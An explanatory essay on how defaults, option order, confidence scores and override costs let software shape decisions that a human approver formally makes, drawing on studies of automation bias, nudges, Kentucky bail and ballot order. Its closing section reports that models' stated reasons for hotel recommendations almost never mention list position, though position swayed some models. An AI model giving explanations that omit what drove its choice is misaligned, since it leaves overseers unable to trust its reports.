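# How defaults, option order and confidence displays can decide for the person who approves, and how to test for it

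## When does the person who approves a decision actually make it?

Many organisations let software prepare a decision and then ask a person to approve it. Doctors sign off on diagnoses that a program suggested, recruiters on lists that a program ranked, and programmers on the commands of an AI agent (software that carries out multi-step tasks on its own). This is fast and leaves somebody to answer for the outcome. Lawmakers rely on it too, as in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. But an approval can mean very little. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who get so many permission prompts from AI agents that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing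 harm without giving them the agency to prevent it.

In an invented case, a benefits caseworker opens a claim for disability support that software has already processed. On her screen, the option "refuse" is ticked, with a score of 92% beside it. A counter shows 60 files in her queue, which gives her seven minutes for each if she has to clear them in a seven-hour day. She clicks "confirm", and the claimant gets a letter of refusal with the caseworker's name at the bottom.

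She is the *approver*, the person whose consent the office formally needs before the refusal of the claim takes effect. That gives her *formal authority*, the right to make the decision. But someone or something else may have *effective authority*, which means actually determining the outcome. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) makes much the same distinction for research teams, arguing that whoever controls which evidence and alternatives reach the person with the final say can shape the decision without any right to approve it. The paper counts an approval as substantive only if the approver can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks and override the recommendation. Without these powers, the checkpoint risks becoming what the paper calls "ceremonial".

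The tick, the score and the clock are all part of the *presentation* of the choice, meaning everything about how a screen or form shows the choice that can change while the case stays the same. Presentation includes the default (the option that is already ticked or that takes effect if the approver does nothing), the order of the options, the displayed confidence, the label showing the source of the advice, and the time allowed.

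A caseworker may confirm a preselected refusal for several reasons, and the office's log looks the same in each case. She may have read the file and found the medical evidence too thin, in which case she would have refused without any software. Or she may have only skimmed the file, because she knows that auditors checked last year's refusals of this type and found nearly all of them sound. If she would go back to reading files in full after one bad audit, this is *warranted deference*, which means following advice because one has good reason to think it right, and stopping when that reason no longer holds. Or she may have been ready to confirm whichever option was ticked. This is *capture*, where the outcome depends on how the choice is presented and not on the approver's assessment of the case.

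### Automation bias and anchoring

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking, or to miss problems it doesn't flag. Researchers distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong advice, as when the caseworker confirms the refusal although a doctor's letter on page nine proves the claim. In an error of omission, the person overlooks a problem because no warning appeared, as when she passes a file with a payment calculated from the wrong month.

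*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports both errors in one experiment. The experimenters gave 120 students near the end of a medical degree nine simulated prescribing tasks, each with one drug order that would endanger the patient. Some tasks had no alerts. Others had faulty alerts, which missed the dangerous order and flagged a harmless drug. Students missed the dangerous order in 49.1% of tasks without alerts and 77.8% of tasks with faulty alerts. They wrongly dropped a safe drug in 7.4% of tasks without alerts and 64.3% of tasks with a false alarm. They made these errors even though the experimenters had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference.

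These participants were students who missed the error half the time even unaided, so the absolute levels are a poor guide to how practising doctors would perform. Experience reduces the bias but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms next to a suggested category. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The "AI" was a simulation whose first ten suggestions were all correct, to build its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, so these figures do not carry over directly to a working clinic. The size of the bias also seems to depend a good deal on circumstances, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists task, interface and accountability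 among the factors.

*Anchoring* is the pull of a number or answer that a person sees before forming their own, whether or not it is relevant. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarises a classic demonstration by Jacowitz and Kahneman from 1995. They had 53 students estimate 15 uncertain quantities and took a low and a high value for each from the answers. They then asked 103 other students whether the true quantity was above or below one of these values before asking them for an estimate. The estimates moved towards the given value on every item. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes the mechanism for a judge who sees a defendant's risk score and then selectively notices evidence that fits it. In the same way, if the caseworker sees the 92% before she opens the file, she could end up reading the file for reasons to refuse.

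### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who supervises a system must meet four conditions to be able to reduce the risks it creates. They treat the effectiveness of this supervision as a matter of degree.

The first is *causal power*, the ability to make a relevant difference. The caseworker has it if clicking "grant" leads to a payment. If a later rule turns every file she overrides back into a refusal, she has only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". An unattractive option is still a real one. If clicking "grant" requires ten minutes of form-filling, that may make her less willing to do it, but she still has causal power.

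*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to see what to do and when. She needs the file, the rule for entitlement, some idea of what the software took into account, and time to put these together, but not perfect knowledge. The time can run out quickly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked subject experts to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating.

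*Self-control* is the capacity to choose any of the available options and then follow through. Exhaustion takes it away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, as may happen to a reviewer on the 55th of 60 files. Deciding quickly doesn't in itself take it away. According to Sterz and colleagues, a worker who hits the stop button just before a robot would injure someone has made a real decision, and so has an experienced caseworker who sees at a glance that a claim arrived a year too late.

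The last condition, *fitting intentions*, is that she wants to do the job properly. Her office can undermine this even when she bears no ill will. If managers rate her by the number of files she closes, taking a second look at a doubtful refusal can lower her rating. Accountability can also strengthen or weaken her intention. If she must write a report after every override but not after a confirmation, she may confirm even when she suspects a mistake.

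On this account, a person is morally responsible if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and effective oversight requires fitting intentions as well. So the caseworker's name on the letter does not make her responsible for the refusal if the screen and the time limit left her unable to understand the case. People appear to sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on overseeing a drone in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than participants with a meaningful choice.

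### A necessary click can be an empty one

The four conditions describe what the caseworker is able and willing to do, but not how her contribution enters the process. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts arrangements by what happens if the person does nothing. In the caseworker's office, no letter goes out until she clicks. She is a necessary link in the causal chain, which Baum and Laux compare to a gate. In a hypothetical second office, each refusal goes out automatically at five o'clock unless a caseworker stops it first. That caseworker can correct a process that runs without her, which they compare to a switch. (The gate is usually called "human in the loop" and the switch "human on the loop", but writers use both terms loosely.) Baum and Laux think the person's role differs in kind between the two, although an influential scale of automation puts them at adjacent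 levels, as if they differed by one step of machine authority.

A mandatory sign-off guarantees that no decision goes out without the approver's click. It doesn't guarantee that the decision would have been different if she had found something different in the file, so it doesn't necessarily give her more control. Suppose the caseworker confirms all 60 files without opening one. None of the 60 letters would have gone out if she had stayed at home, but her view of the claimants had no effect on the decisions because she hadn't formed one.

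The second office shows the reverse. A caseworker there might read every refusal, agree with each and stop none. She makes no causal difference to any letter that day, and still a bad one would not have got past her. Baum and Laux regard this watchfulness as much of what effective oversight consists in, whereas someone who must click "approve" on every decision and does so without judgement is, for them, no overseer at all. (What counts as meaningful involvement in law is a further matter.)

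In practice, most approvers have to both move files along and catch the software's errors. Baum and Laux see a conflict between these jobs, because a person who keeps a process running tends to lose critical distance from it. Where nobody else can check for errors on the spot, they suggest that an independent reviewer look at patterns across many decisions.

### When the adviser is good

An approval can be empty, but a caseworker who follows the software may still be exercising judgment. Advice is meant to influence people, and they ought to follow a good adviser. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, correct alerts cut the share of tasks in which students missed a danger from 49.1% to 8.3%, so a student who resisted those alerts to stay independent would have harmed more of the simulated patients.

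A common measure of influence is the *weight of advice*. It is the distance between a person's initial estimate *I* and final estimate *F*, divided by the distance between *I* and the advice *A*.

*w* = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

If a pathologist first puts the share of tumour cells in a sample at 30%, the software estimates 50% and the pathologist settles on 40%, then *w* is 0.5. A value of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and 1 means the person adopted it entirely. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts make such estimates alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI prediction on the screen. In a related statistical model, the prediction influenced the final figure nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, but this result alone doesn't show it, because sensible averaging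 would look much the same. They note that moving about halfway is generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate, and the experts on the whole did better with the AI than without it. The better evidence of bias in their data is that wrong advice overturned initially correct assessments at a rate of about 7%.

There is a case for confirming every recommendation. Suppose the software recommends refusal in all 60 files, and 92% of such refusals are right. Then about five of the 60 are wrong. If the caseworker can't tell which five, each override is much more likely to spoil a right decision than to correct a wrong one, so she will make the fewest mistakes by confirming all 60. Preemptionism is the philosophical view that, in such a situation, an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasoning. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues instead that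 a person should treat an AI system's output as one reason among others and weigh it with the rest of the evidence. The dispute matters most when the caseworker knows something the software didn't, for example from a doctor's letter that arrived on paper that morning, because a 92% record on files without such letters is weak evidence about a file with one.

### A criterion for capture

The amount of influence, then, cannot separate warranted deference from capture. What the outcome depends on can, and this suggests a criterion: **a decision is the person's own to the extent that it would change with the merits of the case and would not change with irrelevant features of presentation.**

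Write the outcome as *D*(*m*, *p*), where *m* stands for the merits and *p* for the presentation. Hold *p* fixed and change *m*, by putting a decisive doctor's letter into the file or taking it out. Then hold *m* fixed and change *p*, by moving the tick from "refuse" to "grant". If the decision is fully the caseworker's own, the letter changes the outcome and the tick does not. Under complete capture the tick changes it and the letter does not. Most decisions presumably fall somewhere between, and the same caseworker can stand in different places on different files: the tick may hardly matter for an obvious claim and settle a borderline one. (A caseworker who refuses everybody responds to neither. That isn't capture by the screen, but it isn't judgement of the case either.)

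Outcomes can change with the merits even when the person approving them confirms every recommendation, because software that works tolerably well recommends different things for different files. The variation then comes from the software, not from her. We therefore have to hold the recommendation fixed as well, and ask whether she would have granted the claim if the letter had been in the file and the software had still recommended refusal.

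A caseworker who defers with good reason may fail this test on a single file, because she didn't read it closely. The decision she made herself was to follow the software on this class of claims, and evidence about its record would change that decision. The individual refusal is hers only because it follows from that earlier choice. Long use can make it even harder to tell who decided. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who has used a warning system for so long that her sense of which patients are in danger partly comes from it, even when she overrides it. A caseworker in that position could respond to the merits as she sees them and still miss what the software misses.

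A default or a rank may carry real information, in which case it isn't irrelevant. For example, the office might pre-tick "refuse" only for types of claim that nearly always fail on appeal. A caseworker who leans towards the ticked option is then using evidence, so this isn't capture.

This is correct, and it means that relevance depends on how the feature came about. A tick that sits on "refuse" in every file says nothing about this one. A tick that merely repeats the software's recommendation is a subtler case: the tick, the word "refuse" and the 92% all come from one calculation, and she should count it once. Any additional pull that the tick exerts is an effect of presentation. The real trouble is that she usually can't see how the office chose the default. It may be sensible of her to assume a good reason behind it, and there may be none. The outcome then follows the presentation although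 she has done nothing foolish, so a finding of capture need not imply any fault in the approver. (Experimenters can get around the problem by setting the default at random, which strips it of information.)

A different worry is that irrelevant features also sway people who decide without software. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) recounts a 2006 study in which Englich and colleagues found that experienced legal professionals shifted their sentencing decisions towards random, irrelevant numbers. In one experiment, the participants had thrown the dice themselves. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) counts this effect, known as anchoring, among the most robust and widely replicated findings about human decisions. It therefore seems unfair to hold the approval screen to a standard that nobody meets.

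The criterion is a matter of degree, though, so it can apply even to a caseworker whose judgment is swayed by things other than the case. It compares her decisions with those she would make using a different screen, or none. If she wavers just as much without the software, the software hasn't reduced her part in the decision. The criterion also doesn't imply that she decides better on her own. A caseworker steered by a well-chosen default may wrongly refuse fewer people than one whose decisions depend on her mood.

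The objection overlooks direction. A tick on "refuse" pushes all 60 files the same way, in every office that uses the same settings, whereas dice push some sentences up and others down. Nobody chooses how dice land, but somebody chose the tick or could change it. That person has effective authority over the claims the tick settles, quite possibly without knowing it, and without having been given formal authority to decide any of them.

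## How much does a default setting decide?

Whoever sets a default effectively decides the cases it settles, so it matters how many there are. In an organ-donation experiment described in *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), 82% of participants chose to donate when donating was the default, 79% when there was no default, and 42% when not donating was the default. Nearly all of the 40-point gap between the two defaults came from the default against donating. The paper also cites a study by Madrian and Shea, in which 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when membership was the default and 50% when it wasn't.

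### Three reasons to leave a default alone

Psychologists use effort, endorsement and endowment to explain why people tend to stay with a default. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) describes how each would work.

Keeping a default takes no work, while changing it takes at least a click and sometimes much more. Chile used to let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, but later required a notarised statement. If people keep defaults because changing them takes effort, more people should keep the default after a change like Chile's, the default should have no effect when both options take the same number of clicks, and it shouldn't matter who set it.

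People may also take a default as advice from whoever set it, which is the endorsement explanation. If so, the default's effect should depend on how much they trust that person. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite work by Tannenbaum and colleagues in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted the person who set them. If the caseworker learned that a coin toss had placed the tick on "refuse", any endorsement effect should disappear, however many clicks it took to move the tick.

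Endowment means that a person judges the alternatives by comparing them with the default. People tend to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, so what they would give up by leaving the default counts for more than what they would get. They should therefore favour whichever option looks like the existing state of affairs. Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel made policy options more attractive just by labelling them the "status quo". This effect could survive both the coin toss and the equal number of clicks, but it should weaken if the screen showed the claim as undecided rather than already refused.

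Approvers who follow the pre-ticked option can be using evidence only if they treat the tick as an endorsement. Saving a click, or seeing the file as already refused, has no bearing on whether the claim is sound.

### The average effect, and the dispute about it

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets from 35 articles, with 73,675 participants. Each dataset covered people for whom an option was the default and people who had to select it. The default raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, the increase was about 27 percentage points. If a default tick had that effect in the caseworker's office, moving it from "grant" to "refuse" would change the outcome of about 16 of her 60 files.

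The effect in her office could easily be much larger or smaller. Defaults had a statistically significant positive effect in 46 of the datasets, no significant effect in ten, and a negative one in two. Sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the variation in results. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices and apparently smaller ones on environmental choices, perhaps because people hold firmer views about the environment.

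Two trained coders also rated how strongly each study's design drew on effort, endorsement and endowment. A rating one step higher for endorsement or endowment was associated with an effect about 0.3 standard deviations larger. Effort made no detectable difference, but this does not show that it is unimportant.

The studies hardly varied it, so the coders had few differences to detect. The ratings were also a rough substitute for asking participants what they had thought, and most of the variation between studies remained unexplained.

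A separate dispute concerns publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that don't. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 447 effects of *nudges*, changes to the layout of a choice that steer people without taking options away. Defaults are one kind. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), using a method that combines several models of how results go missing, and got an average of 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues used a different correction in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (2022) and also got an estimate near zero.

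The correction affected some types of nudge more than others. For nudges that provide information, the adjusted estimate was 0.00, with strong evidence against an average effect. For nudges that change the structure of the choice, as a preselected option does, it was 0.12, with a credible interval from 0.00 to 0.43, and the evidence was inconclusive about whether they had an average effect. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the estimate for structural nudges rose to 0.23 and the evidence favoured an effect by about 3 to 1. These estimates combine defaults with other structural nudges, so they don't give a corrected effect for defaults alone.

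Joe, Leif and Uri (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, think that the averages are meaningless with or without a correction. The data include a cafeteria study in which people ate more pasta when they got bigger portions (an effect of 3.08) and a study of menus that listed the vegetarian dishes separately (−0.24). Nobody can predict what a default will do from the mean of two such results. They add that publication bias could run the other way for defaults, because researchers may not bother to test an effect that everyone knows about. Jachimowicz and colleagues found some sign of this when their own test suggested that eight studies with larger effects were missing, although they warn that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much. Joe and colleagues also mention that defaults have large effects on whether doctors prescribe generic drugs. Prescribing is closer to the caseworker's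 position than organ donation is, because a doctor decides for somebody else.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes the near-zero averages on statistical grounds. The correction models assume that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. Since 91% of the observed effects are positive, the models imply that many negative results went unpublished. If most nudges do little and a few do a lot, the same data could arise with hardly any results missing. Even in the correction models, the positive true effects average 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. This point is weaker than it looks, because the positive half of any spread-out distribution has a positive mean, so the averages show that effects vary but don't identify which nudges work.

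No one has found a dependable way to predict success, either. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, summarises a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses. The average effect was indistinguishable from zero after correction, and no feature of the studies reliably predicted which would succeed. This is a reason for caution about the endorsement and endowment results too.

Defaults can change a lot of decisions, but the 27-point average is a poor forecast for any particular screen. *The Limits of Defaults* reports that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects. Susceptibility to a nudge also seems to depend on whether the person already wanted the option, and not on whether anyone disclosed the nudge, according to *Emotion Beyond Bias*. If this holds for approvers, a notice saying "this option is preselected" would do little to protect the caseworker's judgement.

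### Bail in Kentucky

Albright (2025, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*) studied about 131,000 bail decisions that Kentucky judges made between March 2011 and June 2013. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court officer described the case to a judge over the phone, and the judge took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to be released. Albright calls release without this requirement "lenient bail".

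The officer also had a risk score from a checklist, which gave each defendant 0 to 24 points for the risk of missing court or being arrested again. Judges heard only whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). In June 2011, a new law recommended lenient bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The scoring method stayed the same. A judge could depart from the recommendation by giving the officer a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

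Before the law, 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants got lenient bail. Afterwards, that share rose by 15 percentage points relative to the share for high-risk defendants. But the law also required the phone call to include the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the increase might come from judges hearing the level for the first time.

To separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the information, Albright compared defendants with 13 and 14 points. Their risk is almost the same, but judges heard "moderate" for one and "high" for the other. Before the law, the rate of lenient bail was 6.5 percentage points higher just below this line than just above it, both because of the label and because more defendants just above the line had an earlier felony conviction. After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points, because defendants just below the line now had the recommendation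 as well. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is the estimated effect of the recommendation.

That figure is still too high if some judges hadn't used the levels before the law. Albright checked this at the line between 5 and 6 points, where the label changes from "low" to "moderate" but the recommendation is the same on both sides. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases (7.9 / 9.9). If *R* is the effect of the recommendation and *L* the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", then

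6.2 = *R* + (1 − 0.8) × *L*

The earlier gap of 6.5 percentage points includes 80% of *L*, so *L* is at most 8.1 points and *R* is between 4.6 and 6.2. Only 16% of defendants who scored 14 got lenient bail, so the recommendation raised the rate by about 30 to 40% for defendants near the line. The gaps from before the law are rather noisy because they come from less than three months of data.

A simpler check supports the same conclusion. Judges learned nothing new from the label "low risk" when a person arrested for a misdemeanour had no risk factors. The rate of lenient bail for these people still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

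Judges still departed from the recommendation in more than half of the low- and moderate-risk cases (31% plus 15 points is 46%). The effect on who stayed in jail seems to have been even smaller. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little to no impact on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. Judges could follow the recommendation more often without much change in incarceration, because a defendant who must post money may be able to pay it and go home.

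The shift is also not necessarily capture. A legislature may tell judges to be more lenient, and a judge who gives weight to that is responding to a legitimate reason. Still, the legislature's choice of cut-off changed the outcome for some defendants without anyone learning anything new about them. Albright calculates that a recommendation in keeping with the judges' previous practice would have applied only to scores below 4, whereas the legislature chose 14. Both cut-offs are consistent with the same risk predictions.

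Albright explains the shift by judges' concern about blame. A judge who releases someone without money bail looks careless if that person then commits a crime, but much less so if the law recommended the release. If recommendations only informed judges, this one should not have changed decisions where judges already knew the risk level. The results fit Albright's explanation, but they would also fit if judges thought they ought to respect the legislature's wishes.

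*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* offers some independent support. Judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to their usual behavior shortly afterward. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. There is no obvious reason why the algorithm's advice would become more informative for a few weeks before an election, but a visible mistake is plainly more damaging to a judge then.

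### When disagreeing costs more than agreeing

An option can work like a default even when it isn't preselected. Suppose the caseworker's screen has two buttons of equal size. "Confirm" closes the file in five seconds, while "Override" opens a form for written reasons that takes four minutes to complete. Disagreeing therefore takes her 235 seconds longer, even though the office may regard the screen as neutral.

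How sure must she be of an error before an override is worth it to her? Let *p* be the probability, in her own estimation, that the refusal is wrong. Let *B* be the number of seconds she would be willing to spend to turn a wrong outcome into a right one, and assume that she minds wrongful refusals and wrongful grants equally. Confirming gives the right outcome with probability 1 − *p* and costs 5 seconds. Overriding gives it with probability *p* and costs 240. Overriding is worthwhile if

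*pB* − 240 > (1 − *p*)*B* − 5

which simplifies to

*p* > ½ + 235 / (2*B*)

If both buttons took equally long, she would override whenever she thought the refusal was more likely wrong than right. With the form, how sure she must be that it is wrong depends on how much a right outcome matters to her.

| Time she would spend to put one file right | How sure of an error she must be |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 99% |
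| 5 minutes | 89% |
| 10 minutes | 70% |
| 30 minutes | 57% |
| 2 hours | 52% |

At ten minutes, she will confirm any refusal that she thinks, after looking at the file, is between 50% and 70% likely to be wrong. Below 235 seconds, she won't override even if she is certain the refusal is wrong. She may well think a wrongful refusal is worse than a wrongful grant, which would lower her threshold for overriding, but the form still raises it above what it would otherwise be.

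The claimant, whose disability support is at stake, would no doubt put the value at far more than two hours. The ten-minute figure is for the caseworker, who fills in the form and has a counter that allows her seven minutes a file. If five of her 60 files are wrong and she overrides all five, the forms take about 20 minutes, which is the time allotted to nearly three other files.

The same formula suggests that effort explains little of what happened in Kentucky. If a few spoken words take a judge five extra seconds and a right outcome is worth ten minutes of the judge's time, the threshold is 50.4%. Fear of blame could raise it much further. If the caseworker expects trouble for a wrong override but none for a wrong confirmation, she may be reluctant to disagree even when the form is short.

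A default can have these effects without anyone intending them. Suppose an AI system fills in the decision and drafts the refusal letter. To agree, the caseworker sends the draft. To disagree, she has to delete it and write her own. The draft also looks like advice, and it makes refusal seem like the status quo, so effort, endorsement and endowment all favor refusal. An experiment that only compared prefilled screens with blank ones couldn't separate these three effects from each other or from the effect of the information in the recommendation. It would need a third group that saw the same recommendation beside an empty form.

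There are reasons to make overrides harder. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made override decisions no better than random. If the caseworker's doubts are equally unreliable, a form that stops her from acting on weak ones will prevent some mistakes in claimants' cases. Requiring written reasons also lets an auditor check why she overrode a recommendation.

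Because the override form takes four minutes, a caseworker overrides only when she cares enough to fill it in, which isn't necessarily when she is right. The office will get more overrides from a conscientious caseworker with poor judgement than from a perceptive one who is behind on her quota. Asking for a short reason for approvals as well as overrides would remove the difference in effort but slow every approval. If the office requires the form only for overrides, it will have trouble finding out whether the form prevents more mistakes than it causes, because when a caseworker considers an override and drops it, the log records an agreement.

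## Does the order of the options change what people choose?

The supplier at the top of a list has an advantage rather like that of a pre-ticked box. Suppose the benefits office buys wheelchairs for people whose claims succeed. An AI system draws up a list of suppliers, and a purchasing officer picks one and signs the order. She has the formal authority, but if she nearly always picks the top supplier, whoever set the sorting rule has effective authority over most of her purchases.

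The effect of option order depends heavily on the setting. In some elections, being listed first on the ballot adds about two percentage points to a candidate's share of the vote, while in others it adds almost nothing. A few AI models choose by position almost regardless of what the options are.

### Why the top of a list does well

People read a list from the top and are less likely to look at entries further down. If the officer stops reading before she reaches a supplier, she can't choose it. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared data on human shoppers with 7,000 shopping sessions by AI agents. Both people and agents inspected low-ranked listings less often, but the drop was smaller for the agents, which searched more widely and tended to skip the middle of the list.

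She may also read each entry properly but stop at the first one that is good enough. This alone can produce a large order effect. Suppose each of five suppliers has a 60% chance of meeting her requirements, independently of the others, and she takes the first that does. The top supplier then gets 60% of the orders, the second gets 24% (0.4 × 0.6), and the fifth gets 1.5%, even though they are equally good on average and she has judged each one she read correctly. If she is stricter, so that each supplier has only a 20% chance of passing, the top one gets 20% and the fifth 8%, and about a third of the time none of the five passes.

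People can also take an option's rank as evidence of its quality. If the approver believes that the system puts the best supplier first, she will treat the top place as a recommendation, as people sometimes treat a default. She will be misled if the system sorts by commission or lists suppliers in whatever order the database returned them.

### Reversed search results and shuffled ballots

Secretly changing the order of options shows whether people choose by merit or by rank. If they choose by merit, a good result should get as many clicks at the bottom of the page as at the top. *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* describes a 2007 experiment in which Pan and colleagues tracked college students' eye movements during ten search tasks. One group saw Google's results in their normal order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole list reversed. The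 students relied on Google's order more than on their own assessment of the results.

The students had presumably found Google useful before, and nothing on the page showed that somebody had tampered with it. The later study, which also used eye tracking, concluded that people still trusted Google's ranking, but less than they had ten years earlier.

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson had undecided voters research an election on a mock search engine, which for some of them put pages favourable to one candidate at the top. Those voters' preferences moved towards that candidate. But many of the participants were Americans reading about an Australian election, so they had little other information, and a single session with a mock search engine is very different from a campaign. The ranking also affected which pages people read, so some of the shift may have come from one-sided reading rather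 than from treating a high rank as a mark of quality.

Ballots give a cleaner test because voters are making real decisions and everyone sees the same names. California used to list incumbents first. According to MIT Election Lab's *Ballot order effects*, the state switched in 1975 to ordering names by an alphabet that officials draw at random, so a candidate named Young can appear above one named Adams. Since the draw is unrelated to the candidates' merits, if those at the top do better on average over many elections, their position must be the cause.

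Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, analysed the statewide elections from 1978 to 2002. Being listed first gained candidates about two percentage points in primaries and nonpartisan races, but very little for major-party candidates in general elections. That last result is disputed. *Prevalence and Moderators of the Candidate Name-Order Effect*, which covers 402 candidates in 76 statewide elections, found a small name-order effect with every method of analysis it used. The evidence is clearer for local elections. Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025), in *Alphabet Soup*, studied more than 29,000 local elections in California between 1995 and 2021 and found that candidates listed first got more votes.

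The most likely explanation is that primary voters can't use party labels to choose, because all the candidates belong to the same party. A voter who has never heard of any of them may settle for the first one they don't object to. Even then, a two-point effect is small. It can decide a close race, but nearly all votes stay the same.

### When people hardly react to order

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025), 30 people each made 50 choices between two products from an online shop. They chose the product they viewed first 4 percentage points more often than the other, roughly 52% against 48%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

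This result makes a gap of 20 points look unlikely for shoppers in this setting, but order may still have had a smaller effect. If all 1,500 choices were independent, the result would be compatible with a gap of anywhere from about −1 to +9 points, and the real uncertainty is greater because each person made 50 of the choices. The shoppers had only two products to compare, so they had little reason to stop early, and they could use prices and ratings to decide.

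Other experiments have found much larger effects. Cherep and colleagues cite one by Mantonakis and colleagues in which the first of two items had an advantage of around 30%, and mention settings where the last item did better. The human evidence as a whole suggests that order matters most when people know little about the options or can't easily tell them apart, when looking further takes time, and when they think the order means something. A purchasing officer with a long list and a full queue may well be in that position, though probably not if she has bought from all the suppliers for years.

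The effect can also grow over time if earlier choices determine the order. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes the Music Lab experiments, in which Salganik, Dodds and Watts let people download unfamiliar songs from a set of 48. They split participants into separate "worlds", most of which showed how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Success was more unequal and harder to predict in these worlds than in a world without the counts, and more so when the songs were listed by popularity than when they appeared in a random grid. An early lead, which owed a good deal to luck, moved a song up the list, where it got more downloads.

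Songs that people liked a lot when they chose independently did tend to recover eventually. An office that sorts suppliers by past orders has the same feedback loop, because the officer's earlier choices affect the ranking she sees later. The office may never make enough purchases for the better supplier to catch up.

### When an AI system draws up the list

The order in which a system reads the candidates can also affect which one it puts at the top of the list it prepares. Columbia Business School's *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025) reports experiments by Brucks and Toubia, who asked GPT and Llama models which of two sets of countries was more similar to a third. The models picked the first set in 63% of 5,447 prompts, and in 64% of the trials in a larger follow-up. Telling them that the order didn't matter made no significant difference. Averaging the answers over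 many prompts with different orders and wordings reduced this to about 50%.

An average of 50% means that neither position has an advantage any more, but we can't tell from it which option is better. A model that always picks the first of two suppliers will pick each half the time if we ask it in both orders, just as if it had found them equally good.

The effect of order varied widely among the 17 models that Cherep and colleagues tested in their shop. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the product it viewed first by 89 points, choosing it about 94% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one it viewed last by 35 points. For most of the others, order made no significant difference when the products differed in rating and price. When the experimenters equalised the ratings, or both ratings and prices, order significantly affected 13 of the 17 models, usually in favour of the product viewed last.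 Gemini 2.5 Pro's order bias rose from 2 points to 47. The human participants never saw these equalised pairs, so the finding that people were steadier than the models applies only to products that differ in some obvious way.

Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*. They gave 12 models lists of five invented hotels and asked them to recommend one hotel from each list. They randomly set each hotel's price, guest rating, several other features and place in the list. Averaged over the models, a hotel in one of the lower four places was 2 to 4 percentage points less likely to be recommended than a hotel at the top. If order didn't matter, each place would get 20% of the recommendations, but these figures imply about 22% for the top and 19% for the bottom.

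Most of the models were nearly neutral, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the hotel at the top of the list an advantage of about 26 percentage points. If the other four hotels were chosen equally often, the top one would be chosen about 41% of the time and each of the others about 15%. An office that relied on the average for all 12 models would badly misjudge Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Each model also had to give a reason for its recommendation, and at most 0.7% of these reasons mentioned the hotel's place in the list. The reasons matched fairly well with the features that affected the recommendations, but a person who reads them to check the choice will learn about ratings and prices and almost never about position.

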